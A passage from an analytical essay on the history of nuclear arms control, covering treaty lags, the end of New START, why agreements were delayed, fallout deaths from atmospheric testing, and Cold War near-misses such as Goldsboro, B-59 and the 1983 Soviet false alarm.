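The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted about two-thirds of their tests after signing the treaty. McNamara had predicted something like this in July 1962, when he told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let American underground testing continue without worry about Soviet cheating. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine, which made the arms race easier to continue.

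The treaty did impose one practical limit, on the size of tests, because very large explosions are difficult to contain underground. The biggest American underground test, in 1971, yielded a little under five megatons, a third of Bravo's yield. Neither side could easily have tested another 50-megaton bomb. By 1963, though, the United States was already moving to smaller warheads, which designers could perfect underground.

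The treaty worked well as a public health measure but did almost nothing to limit weapons. The American stockpile doubled about four times between Nehru's appeal in 1954 and the signing in 1963, and the treaty did not require anyone to give up warheads. It also removed the grievance that had made testing a popular issue, which may be one reason governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban.

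### The lag, treaty by treaty

The United States exploded the first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. The lags below run from that test to the signing of each treaty or, for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to the day its founding statute took effect. World warhead totals are rounded, and those from the 1980s on are rougher because outside estimates of the Soviet arsenal differ by thousands.

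| Agreement | Date | Subject | Years from July 1945 | World's warheads | Lag it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | Promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that its materials stay out of weapons | 12.0 | 6,000 | Governance lag, in the loosest sense |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | Bans all but underground tests | 18.1 | 33,000 | Agreement lag |
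| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | July 1968 | Limits the spread of weapons to more countries | 23.0 | 39,000 | Governance lag for the spread of weapons |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | Cap long-range missile launchers and missile defences | 26.9 | 41,000 | Limitation lag |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | Abolishes land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | 42.4 | Over 60,000 | None; first to abolish a class of weapon |
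| START I | July 1991 | Cuts long-range weapons | 46.0 | About 50,000 | None; first deep cuts in long-range weapons |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Bans all nuclear explosions | 51.2 | 30,000 to 40,000 | None; never in force |

The table supports premise 2. Even on the most generous reading, the first institution came twelve years after the first explosion, when the world had about 6,000 nuclear weapons. Counting from the Mike test of November 1952 shortens each interval by a little over seven years, but the first limit on the weapons still came almost twenty years after that test.

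The IAEA grew out of a speech Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in December 1953. It was much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have owned the dangerous plants. The IAEA checks the records and materials of plants that governments own. Its founding statute placed no limit on the weapons of countries that already had them. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, but they had agreed mostly on how to supervise other countries' civilian programmes, so it is arguable whether the IAEA closed the agreement lag after twelve years.

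The NPT expanded the IAEA's work by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. Those countries also promised not to acquire the weapons. The five countries that had tested them by 1967 promised to pursue disarmament, but the treaty set no numerical targets or deadline for this. The treaty has probably had more effect than any other in the table. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

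SALT I, the first set of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, closed the limitation lag by limiting the weapons themselves. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the ABM Treaty restricted defences against the missiles. Like the Partial Test Ban, these agreements covered things that each side could check from outside, since satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit them. Both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. The world's stockpile rose by about half in the fourteen years after SALT I.

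The INF Treaty brought regular inspections to Soviet soil 41 years after Baruch asked for them. By then the Soviet leader was Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted more openness for his own reasons. Once relations improved, cuts came quickly, sometimes before the treaties that required them. START I took effect only in December 1994, but the American stockpile had already dropped from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, largely because both presidents announced reductions without negotiating them. SALT I, by contrast, came years before any reduction, so a treaty's date can give a misleading idea of when restraint began.

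### A complete test ban that never took effect

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most nuclear powers have still observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since the 1990s, and North Korea carried out the last confirmed test in 2017.

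That moratorium is now in doubt. The United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). On 15 November 2026, Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian ambassador, repeated that Russia would respond if the United States or anyone else tested, according to RT's *Ульянов* (2026).

Washington also accuses China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion equal to about 10 tons of TNT in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that China denies having tested, and that the American mission to the United Nations called the supposed norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" when it announced an event there in October. CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's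 test sites and laboratories, but Chinese officials denied proposing them.

The dispute closely resembles the one in Geneva, but the explosions are much smaller. In 1958 the experts hoped to catch most underground tests above five kilotons. Monitoring now has a high probability of detecting explosions above one kiloton anywhere, and the alleged Chinese test was 500 times smaller than the experts' threshold. Teller's worry about muffled explosions has also returned. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot muffled nuclear tests. Better instruments have greatly narrowed the gap in verification, but a government that demands proof of no explosions at all can still say that the gap exists. A separate question, closer to the one McNamara asked,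 is whether a 10-ton explosion would help a country with an established arsenal enough to matter.

### The end of New START

Limits on the two largest arsenals have now lapsed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

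*After New START* (2026) describes this as the first time since the early 1970s that the two countries have had no legally binding limits on their strategic forces. However, SALT I's freeze on missile launchers expired in 1977, its successor never took effect, and no treaty in force capped long-range missiles and bombers until 1994. For most of that time, both governments still kept roughly to the lapsed or unratified limits.

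Something similar could happen again. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea but that the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister told parliament in February 2026 that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials want a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China said that month that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first.

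The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties, but their five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, and the conference's president called it "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that successive drafts dropped a call for a successor to New START, a passage on halting production of fissile material, and criticism of countries expanding their arsenals. The last attempt still failed, over a single paragraph on Iran. The parties' legal obligations did not change, and the next review is not until 2031.

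Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of its kind. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may be a small opening. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament. The day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)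 that the conditions for formal disarmament talks, with or without China, did not yet exist.

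## Whether speed caused the lag

Premise 3 is that the speed of nuclear development was a substantial cause of the delay in governing it. The delay has two other possible explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union may have wanted such different things that they would not have agreed even if the technology had developed more slowly. Or they may both have wanted limits but lacked a safe way to check compliance. All three causes could have operated at once, but each would have left different evidence.

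| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Speed | Governments limit slow-changing weapons sooner, and agree on fast-changing ones soon after the growth stops |
| Rivalry | Agreements follow changes in the rivals' interests, strength or leaders, whatever the technology is doing |
| Verification | Rivals limit only what they can check without exposing their secrets |

### How speed could delay an agreement

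A plan to control a weapon depends on who has it and how much they have. If either changes during the negotiations, the plan can go out of date before anyone signs it.

The American monopoly was short, but negotiators had already admitted a stalemate fifteen months before the Soviet test of August 1949 ended it. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead treats the test as the event that ended the chance for a central atomic authority. The test did make the 1946 plans obsolete after just three years, because they assumed that only one country had bombs to give up.

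Growing stockpiles caused a more lasting problem. Any scheme to abolish nuclear weapons needs an accurate account of the fissile material that countries have already made. If inspectors could have traced 99% of the American supply in 1946, the missing 1% would not have been enough for a single bomb. By 1959, when the United States had 12,298 warheads, the missing 1% would have been enough for about 120. A rival that had given up its own weapons would have had to trust that those 120 did not exist. Hidden warheads are less of a problem under a cap, because a hundred of them matter much less to a country that keeps thousands. Growth therefore made the abolition plans of the 1940s harder to carry out, but it made limits like those of 1972 easier to accept.

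New weapons also gained defenders. In August 1945, hardly anyone in the American armed services had made plans around the bomb. A decade later, an Army general was asking for 151,000 nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials were resisting a halt to testing.

Expertise took time to develop too. Belfield (2022) notes in *Are you really in a race?* that four founding texts of arms control appeared in 1960 and 1961, all with links to a joint seminar at Harvard and MIT. Many participants went into government and later contributed to the 1972 agreements. If negotiators needed those ideas, fifteen years of the delay went into working them out, and a technology that developed more slowly would have been less advanced when the ideas were ready.

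### Rivals with different aims

Slower development of the bomb would not have helped the two governments agree if they wanted incompatible outcomes. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise this in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other. Both then had an interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else.

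Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with that ability gives up much less by accepting a limit than a country without it. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, so a ban it could not trust might have left it permanently exposed.

This account fits 1968 and 1972 better than 1963. According to Belfield, American intelligence concluded in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with about forty American ones. Soviet bombers and shorter-range missiles could already have done terrible damage in Europe, so the United States was not invulnerable, but the Soviet Union was still far behind when it signed the Partial Test Ban in 1963.

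Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, doubts that the search for a stable balance is enough to explain the talks, because the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that McNamara expected as many as eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Germany, to have nuclear weapons by 1973. He thought many others might follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of what it had been. Negotiations on the NPT began in earnest in 1965. In this case, technical progress gave the rivals a reason to agree, because cheaper bombs threatened them both.

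Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve stability and its adversaries want to overturn the status quo. That is hard to reconcile with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, under which both sides gave up deployed weapons. Rivals can sign a treaty even when they want different things. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty.

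Adversaries do need some common interest, though. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues for asking why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Daley similarly points out that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where there is none.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin by asking why rivals rarely agree to arm less. Such agreements could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money spent on armed forces, which was about 2.2% of the world's economic output in 2016. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they are rare, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

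Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn too much, since someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and use a model to work out when it prevents an agreement.

In the model, one state might arm and the other watches it. In each period the watching state either offers a settlement of whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to work on a new weapon. The work costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in that period. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to future gains, the state will not cheat secretly if

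[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the total that the agreement saves the two sides, and the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state would gain from having the weapon. The bracketed expression is the chance of losing the reward, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the watching state detects the unfinished work. With a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of detection, that chance is 55%. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

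Spies and satellites are sometimes likely enough to detect cheating that rivals can reach what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, one without inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors. The inspecting state could then use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and start building weapons. If these alternatives are together worth more than the agreement, one side will break it. An open deal is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is intrusive enough to catch cheating but not so intrusive that it invites an attack.

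The model represents speed with λ. The faster a country can build a weapon in secret, the more closely its rival has to watch. But Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would be possible however quickly a country could arm. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of any cheating immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of arming. So in the model, speed prevents agreement only when inspections are dangerous because they reveal more than compliance.

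This result does not settle premise 3, because λ measures how fast one country could cheat, not how fast weapons are improving for everyone. The technology in the model never changes, so no plan can go out of date. The model also supports the point about large stockpiles. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would shift the balance less under the higher limit.

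### What inspections would have revealed

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three settings that differ in period, weapons and countries. The first is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

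Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian aircraft and their factories could turn to military work quickly, and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". This case gives the speed explanation some support, since slow construction helped make battleships easy to limit.

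American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from early in the Cold War. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 report in which the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but risk more "sensitive disclosures" by the United States. According to a secret American paper from 1963, the Soviet Union objected to inspectors mainly for military reasons, because access to its territory might reveal targets.

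In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they could not accept such inspections either. SALT I succeeded eight years later with a similar idea but no inspectors. Satellites could now count launchers, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to the satellites, but they also note in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Since monitoring had improved and the balance had become more even over the same period, we cannot separate their effects by comparing these two cases.

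The talks on intermediate-range missiles give clearer evidence. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights, and critics called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. A narrower problem remained at one Soviet plant, which made both a missile that the treaty would ban and one that it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage inside its closed canister, so inspectors could identify a banned missile while learning little about the permitted one.

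The new Soviet leadership also came to think that inspections had risked embarrassment more than defeat. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting about conventional forces, General Akhromeev objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were, and the civilians outvoted him. The treaty followed in 1987. Gorbachev's wish for better relations surely also mattered, but he still needed a form of inspection that both militaries could tolerate.

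Verification explains the content of agreements better than their dates. It explains why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but not why Khrushchev refused the same kind of treaty in 1959, when each side could already have monitored it from outside the other's territory.

Coe and Vaynman also think the problem of verification causes much of the domestic opposition to arms control. If inspections revealed nothing an adversary could exploit, they argue, governments could adopt whatever level of inspection satisfied their most suspicious faction. That would reassure a senator worried about Soviet cheating, but it would not satisfy a general who wanted 151,000 weapons.

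### Slower weapons and calmer years

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, which suggests that speed alone did not cause the lag in international control. Unlike a treaty, the Act did not need Stalin's consent. But it was also an easier task, because it put no limit on weapons.

If speed caused the lag, agreement should also have become easier once the weapons stopped growing so fast in size and number. By the end of the 1960s, the largest tests were over and the American stockpile had passed its peak. Designers kept improving missiles and warheads, but negotiators had far more stable conditions than their predecessors. They still did not finish a complete test ban until 1996.

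Limits on a mature technology can also lapse. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) identifies Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending New START. Neither obstacle arose because a weapon was too new for diplomats to understand.

Other weapons offer a rough check on whether slower technologies got rules sooner.

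| Weapon | Starting point | First binding agreement | Binding limit on the weapons themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern battleships | Launch of HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | 16 years (Washington Naval Treaty, 1922) | 16 years (same treaty) |
| Poison gas | Chlorine attack at Ypres, 1915 | 10 years (Geneva Protocol, 1925, on use) | 78 years (Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993) |
| Fission bomb | First explosion, 1945 | 18 years (Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963, on testing) | 27 years (SALT I, 1972) |

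Governments banned the use of gas sooner than they reached any agreement on nuclear weapons, as we would expect if speed caused the lag. But they took almost three times as long to ban possession of gas, even though chemical weapons never grew nearly as fast as nuclear weapons.

Inspections again caused much of the trouble. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle during the chemical weapons talks but wanted them to be voluntary, and moved towards accepting mandatory ones only from the mid-1980s. The US government was divided. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities, but the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies opposed it because they did not want to open unrelated sites to Soviet inspectors.

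Biological weapons have no clear starting date, but their history shows that an agreement without verification may achieve little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned all such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had shut down its own programme. Even after the Soviet programme came to light, the American government rejected routine inspections, primarily to protect its biodefence work, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman quote.

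These are only a few cases, and the weapons differed in more than speed. Gas was never as valuable to its owners as nuclear weapons were, so it should have been easier to give up. This makes the 78-year lag harder to explain by the pace of technology.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

Some of the speed was also governments' own choice, often because they misjudged an opponent. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Belfield recounts that Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942. Its officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

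American intelligence made a similar mistake about missiles. In 1958 it predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. It eventually found four, all at a single site. Belfield estimates that fear of this "missile gap" brought American development and stockpiling forward by around five years. Five years seems too long for development, since the United States had already tried to launch an intercontinental missile in June 1957, five months before an official report warned of a gap. The fear more plausibly explains how many missiles the United States built. An earlier scare over Soviet bombers had helped push the American bomber fleet past 2,500, while the Soviet Union built only 93 of the long-range model that had caused the scare.

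Officials could also underestimate a rival, as Groves did when he predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. But where officials moved fast because they feared a rival, rivalry caused the speed, so it makes little sense to count speed and rivalry as separate causes of the lag.

Belfield also wonders what would have happened if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, when international control might have had much better prospects. The idea is plausible, but it concerns the date of the bomb more than the pace of its development. The bomb could have arrived just as suddenly in 1955, and the United States would still have had to deal with Stalin if a slow programme had finished in 1945.

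### How much of the delay speed explains

Eisenhower offered an atmospheric test ban four years before the first treaty, so technical change was not the obstacle for the last four of the eighteen years it took. Between that treaty and SALT I, fast progress probably helped. Missiles let the Soviet Union negotiate from a more equal position, and rockets put reconnaissance satellites into orbit. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went up about six weeks after the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile.

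Speed mattered most during a few short periods when an agreement was still possible but soon would not be. Hatz finds a similar idea in several studies, which describe brief windows when a new technology makes ambitious proposals politically viable. Bohr made his case thirteen months before Hiroshima. Fermi and Rabi proposed their pledge three months before Truman approved the hydrogen bomb. The 1952 panel wanted thermonuclear tests banned before the first one, which took place that November. Stalin died four months later. A slower programme would have kept each option open longer, and the test ban might have remained possible until both the United States and the Soviet Union had new leaders.

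It is not clear that anyone would have used the extra time. Roosevelt and Churchill considered Bohr's proposal and rejected it, and Acheson understood what the 1952 panel wanted. More time helps only if circumstances change in the meantime and somebody has a workable plan ready. The intermediate-range missile talks are an example of such preparation. Coe and Vaynman report that in late 1983, after the first round had collapsed, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. The laboratory was developing specific designs by 1986, when Gorbachev was ready to negotiate seriously. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) recommends such technical preparation even when a political opportunity seems unlikely.

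Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weak form. Rivalry and the danger of inspections would probably have delayed agreement for most of those eighteen years even if the weapons had developed slowly, and speed may have added a few years at most. Speed had a much larger effect on what was left to negotiate. In 1952 a test ban might have kept multi-megaton bombs from becoming practical weapons. By 1972 the world had about 41,000 warheads, and the negotiators settled for a five-year freeze on missile launchers.

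## Whether the lag made nuclear catastrophe more likely

Premise 4 is that the delay in governing nuclear weapons raised the chance of catastrophe. No country has fought a nuclear war since 1945, so most of the evidence, apart from deaths caused by nuclear testing, concerns disasters that did not happen.

### Deaths from atmospheric testing

Researchers usually estimate deaths from fallout by adding up everyone's radiation doses and multiplying the total, in person-sieverts, by the number of cancer deaths each person-sievert causes. Much of the evidence on this risk comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

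*Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025), a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, describes a calculation of this kind from 1991. The calculation used United Nations figures for the world's dose from atmospheric tests by the year 2000, 5.44 million person-sieverts, and assumed about eight cancer deaths per 100 person-sieverts. The result was 430,000 cancer deaths, with a 90% range of 320,000 to 650,000.

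The same method gave 2.4 million deaths in the very long run, because carbon-14 from the tests stays radioactive for thousands of years. A later review estimated 1.5 million over 10,000 years. Casey-Maslen and colleagues settle on about two million and think the real number is higher, since recent studies have found more cancer at low doses than the older risk figures imply. They also expect a similar number of deaths from heart and circulatory disease. The figure for 2000 is more useful than the long-run ones, which assume that cancer will be about as deadly thousands of years from now as it is now.

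The government scientists Simon, Bouville and Land estimated in American Scientist (2006) that fallout from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States (95% range 11,300 to 212,000). They expected about 400,000 cases in the same population without any fallout. They attributed another 22,000 cancers, half of them fatal, to radiation from fallout outside the body, which matches the official estimate of about 11,000 American deaths. A National Academies summary attributes most of those 11,000 deaths to thyroid cancer, but that is hard to reconcile with the disease's fatality rate of less than one in ten.

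These numbers are small beside the 60 million or so cancers that Simon and his co-authors expected among Americans alive in 1952. The burden was much heavier near the test sites. Among about 14,000 Marshall Islanders, they estimated 219 extra thyroid cancers on top of the 126 that would normally have occurred.

Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, estimated a much higher American death toll by comparing death rates in counties that received more and less fallout from Nevada. His main long-run models imply between 90,700 and 279,900 extra deaths from all causes within ten years, and another model implies about 360,000. This method can detect harms that dose calculations leave out, but it can also pick up unrelated differences between counties. Meyers checked for this and found no link between fallout and deaths from car accidents, tuberculosis or diabetes. But cancer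 accounts for less than a quarter of his extra deaths, and the evidence that such low doses kill people in other ways is less settled.

Meyers also estimates that the Partial Test Ban saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives. Later tests in Nevada, nearly all underground, had about 35 times the combined yield of the atmospheric tests he studied, so he scaled up the deaths to match. He acknowledges that the United States would probably have tested smaller bombs if it had kept testing above ground, and that public opposition might have ended those tests anyway.

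An earlier ban would still have saved many lives. Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the tests of 1961 and 1962 released more than half the explosive energy of all atmospheric tests. If deaths are roughly proportional to energy, accepting the 1959 offer would have prevented around a million of the two million long-run cancer deaths. This estimate is crude, because some bombs produced far more fallout than others of the same yield. But the harm followed directly from the lack of a ban, and the ban that later stopped most of it had been available since 1959.

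### The bombs that fell on North Carolina

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. A detonation would have been about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

Both bombs had been set to "safe", but the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) reports that the forces of the crash set off arming steps that a person normally had to perform. One bomb came down by parachute, and its firing mechanism operated when it landed. A single low-voltage switch, still in the safe position, prevented a nuclear explosion. On the other bomb, the impact moved the corresponding switch to "armed", but the bomb had not completed the other arming steps.

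Engineers have disagreed about how close the 1961 Goldsboro accident came to a nuclear explosion. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) quotes an account from Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, in which the bomb could be described either as having worked exactly as designed or as having had only one safety device left, a switch. The same account mentions more than 30 other incidents in which this type of switch had moved by accident. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety specialist, concluded in 1969 that the bomb was not safe enough for aircraft on constant alert.

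A missing safeguard clearly contributed to the danger at Goldsboro, but the United States could add it without a treaty. According to *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash*, an encyclopedia article, engineers had already designed a safer switch, and after the accident the military withdrew the bombs that lacked it until they could be modified. Flights by armed bombers continued for another seven years. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that they ended only after two more bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed, in Spain and Greenland. Keeping armed bombers on the ground, whether by agreement or by an American decision alone, would have reduced this danger.

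### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The American forces did not know that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had a torpedo with a nuclear warhead on board.

The submarine surfaced that night because its batteries had run down. The National Security Archive (2022) published an account by Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, who described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and guns firing. According to another Soviet commander, Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back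 and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The evidence for this story is weak in places. Arkhipov never publicly described his part, and the men who did had not seen the exchange. Peace News reports that three officers agreed Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready while the submarine was still underwater, a different moment from the one on the conning tower. In the popular version, told in National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, a launch needed the consent of three officers and Arkhipov alone refused. According to *Vasily Arkhipov*, another encyclopedia article, the historian Sergey Radchenko pointed out in 2024 that the evidence for Arkhipov's role rests on oral testimony. The accounts agree that a frightened captain considered using a nuclear weapon, but how near he came to firing it remains uncertain.

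Clearer rules would probably have helped. The United States had issued a notice explaining its surfacing signals, but Savitsky mistook them for an attack. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They could plausibly have agreed on something similar ten years earlier, since it didn't require inspectors or revealing secrets. A coded lock on the torpedo would also have helped, as long as the captain didn't have the code.

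Other weapons were beyond the leaders' immediate control that day. According to the National Security Archive, American fighters sent to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia carried nuclear missiles. A false warning of a Soviet attack came a few days later. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had arranged to signal an imminent attack with two telephone calls a minute apart, each consisting of three short breaths. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) recounts that the calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence officer who took them, decided not to pass the warning on.

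### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

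Specialists dispute how much depended on Petrov. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that several more layers of command stood between Petrov and a decision to launch, and that commanders would have sought confirmation from ground radar, which would have found nothing. A wrong report from Petrov would still have reached nervous leaders who had less than half an hour to decide.

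This incident gives premise 4 little support, because by 1983 both the agreement lag and the limitation lag were over. The hotline between Moscow and Washington had been working for twenty years, and a 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects that might lead to nuclear war. Neither measure gave Petrov a better satellite or more time. An agreement to keep fewer missiles ready for immediate launch might have helped, but the nuclear powers still have no such agreement. Daryl Kimball again urged them to abandon plans for prompt retaliation in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

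Historians draw opposite lessons from such incidents. The Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, which Pelopidas co-wrote, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful. Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret good judgement. Cowell and Petrov were both right, which could be evidence that sensible people hold such jobs or that the world was lucky to have those two on duty.

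### What survival can show

If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

chance of no war = (1 − p)^n.

If the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1%, the chance of avoiding one for the eighteen years before the Partial Test Ban was about 83% (0.99^18). Those years would therefore probably have passed without nuclear war even at a risk that most people would consider unacceptable.

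| Yearly chance of nuclear war | No war in 18 years | No war in 27 years | No war in 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| 1% | 83% | 76% | 44% |
| 5% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

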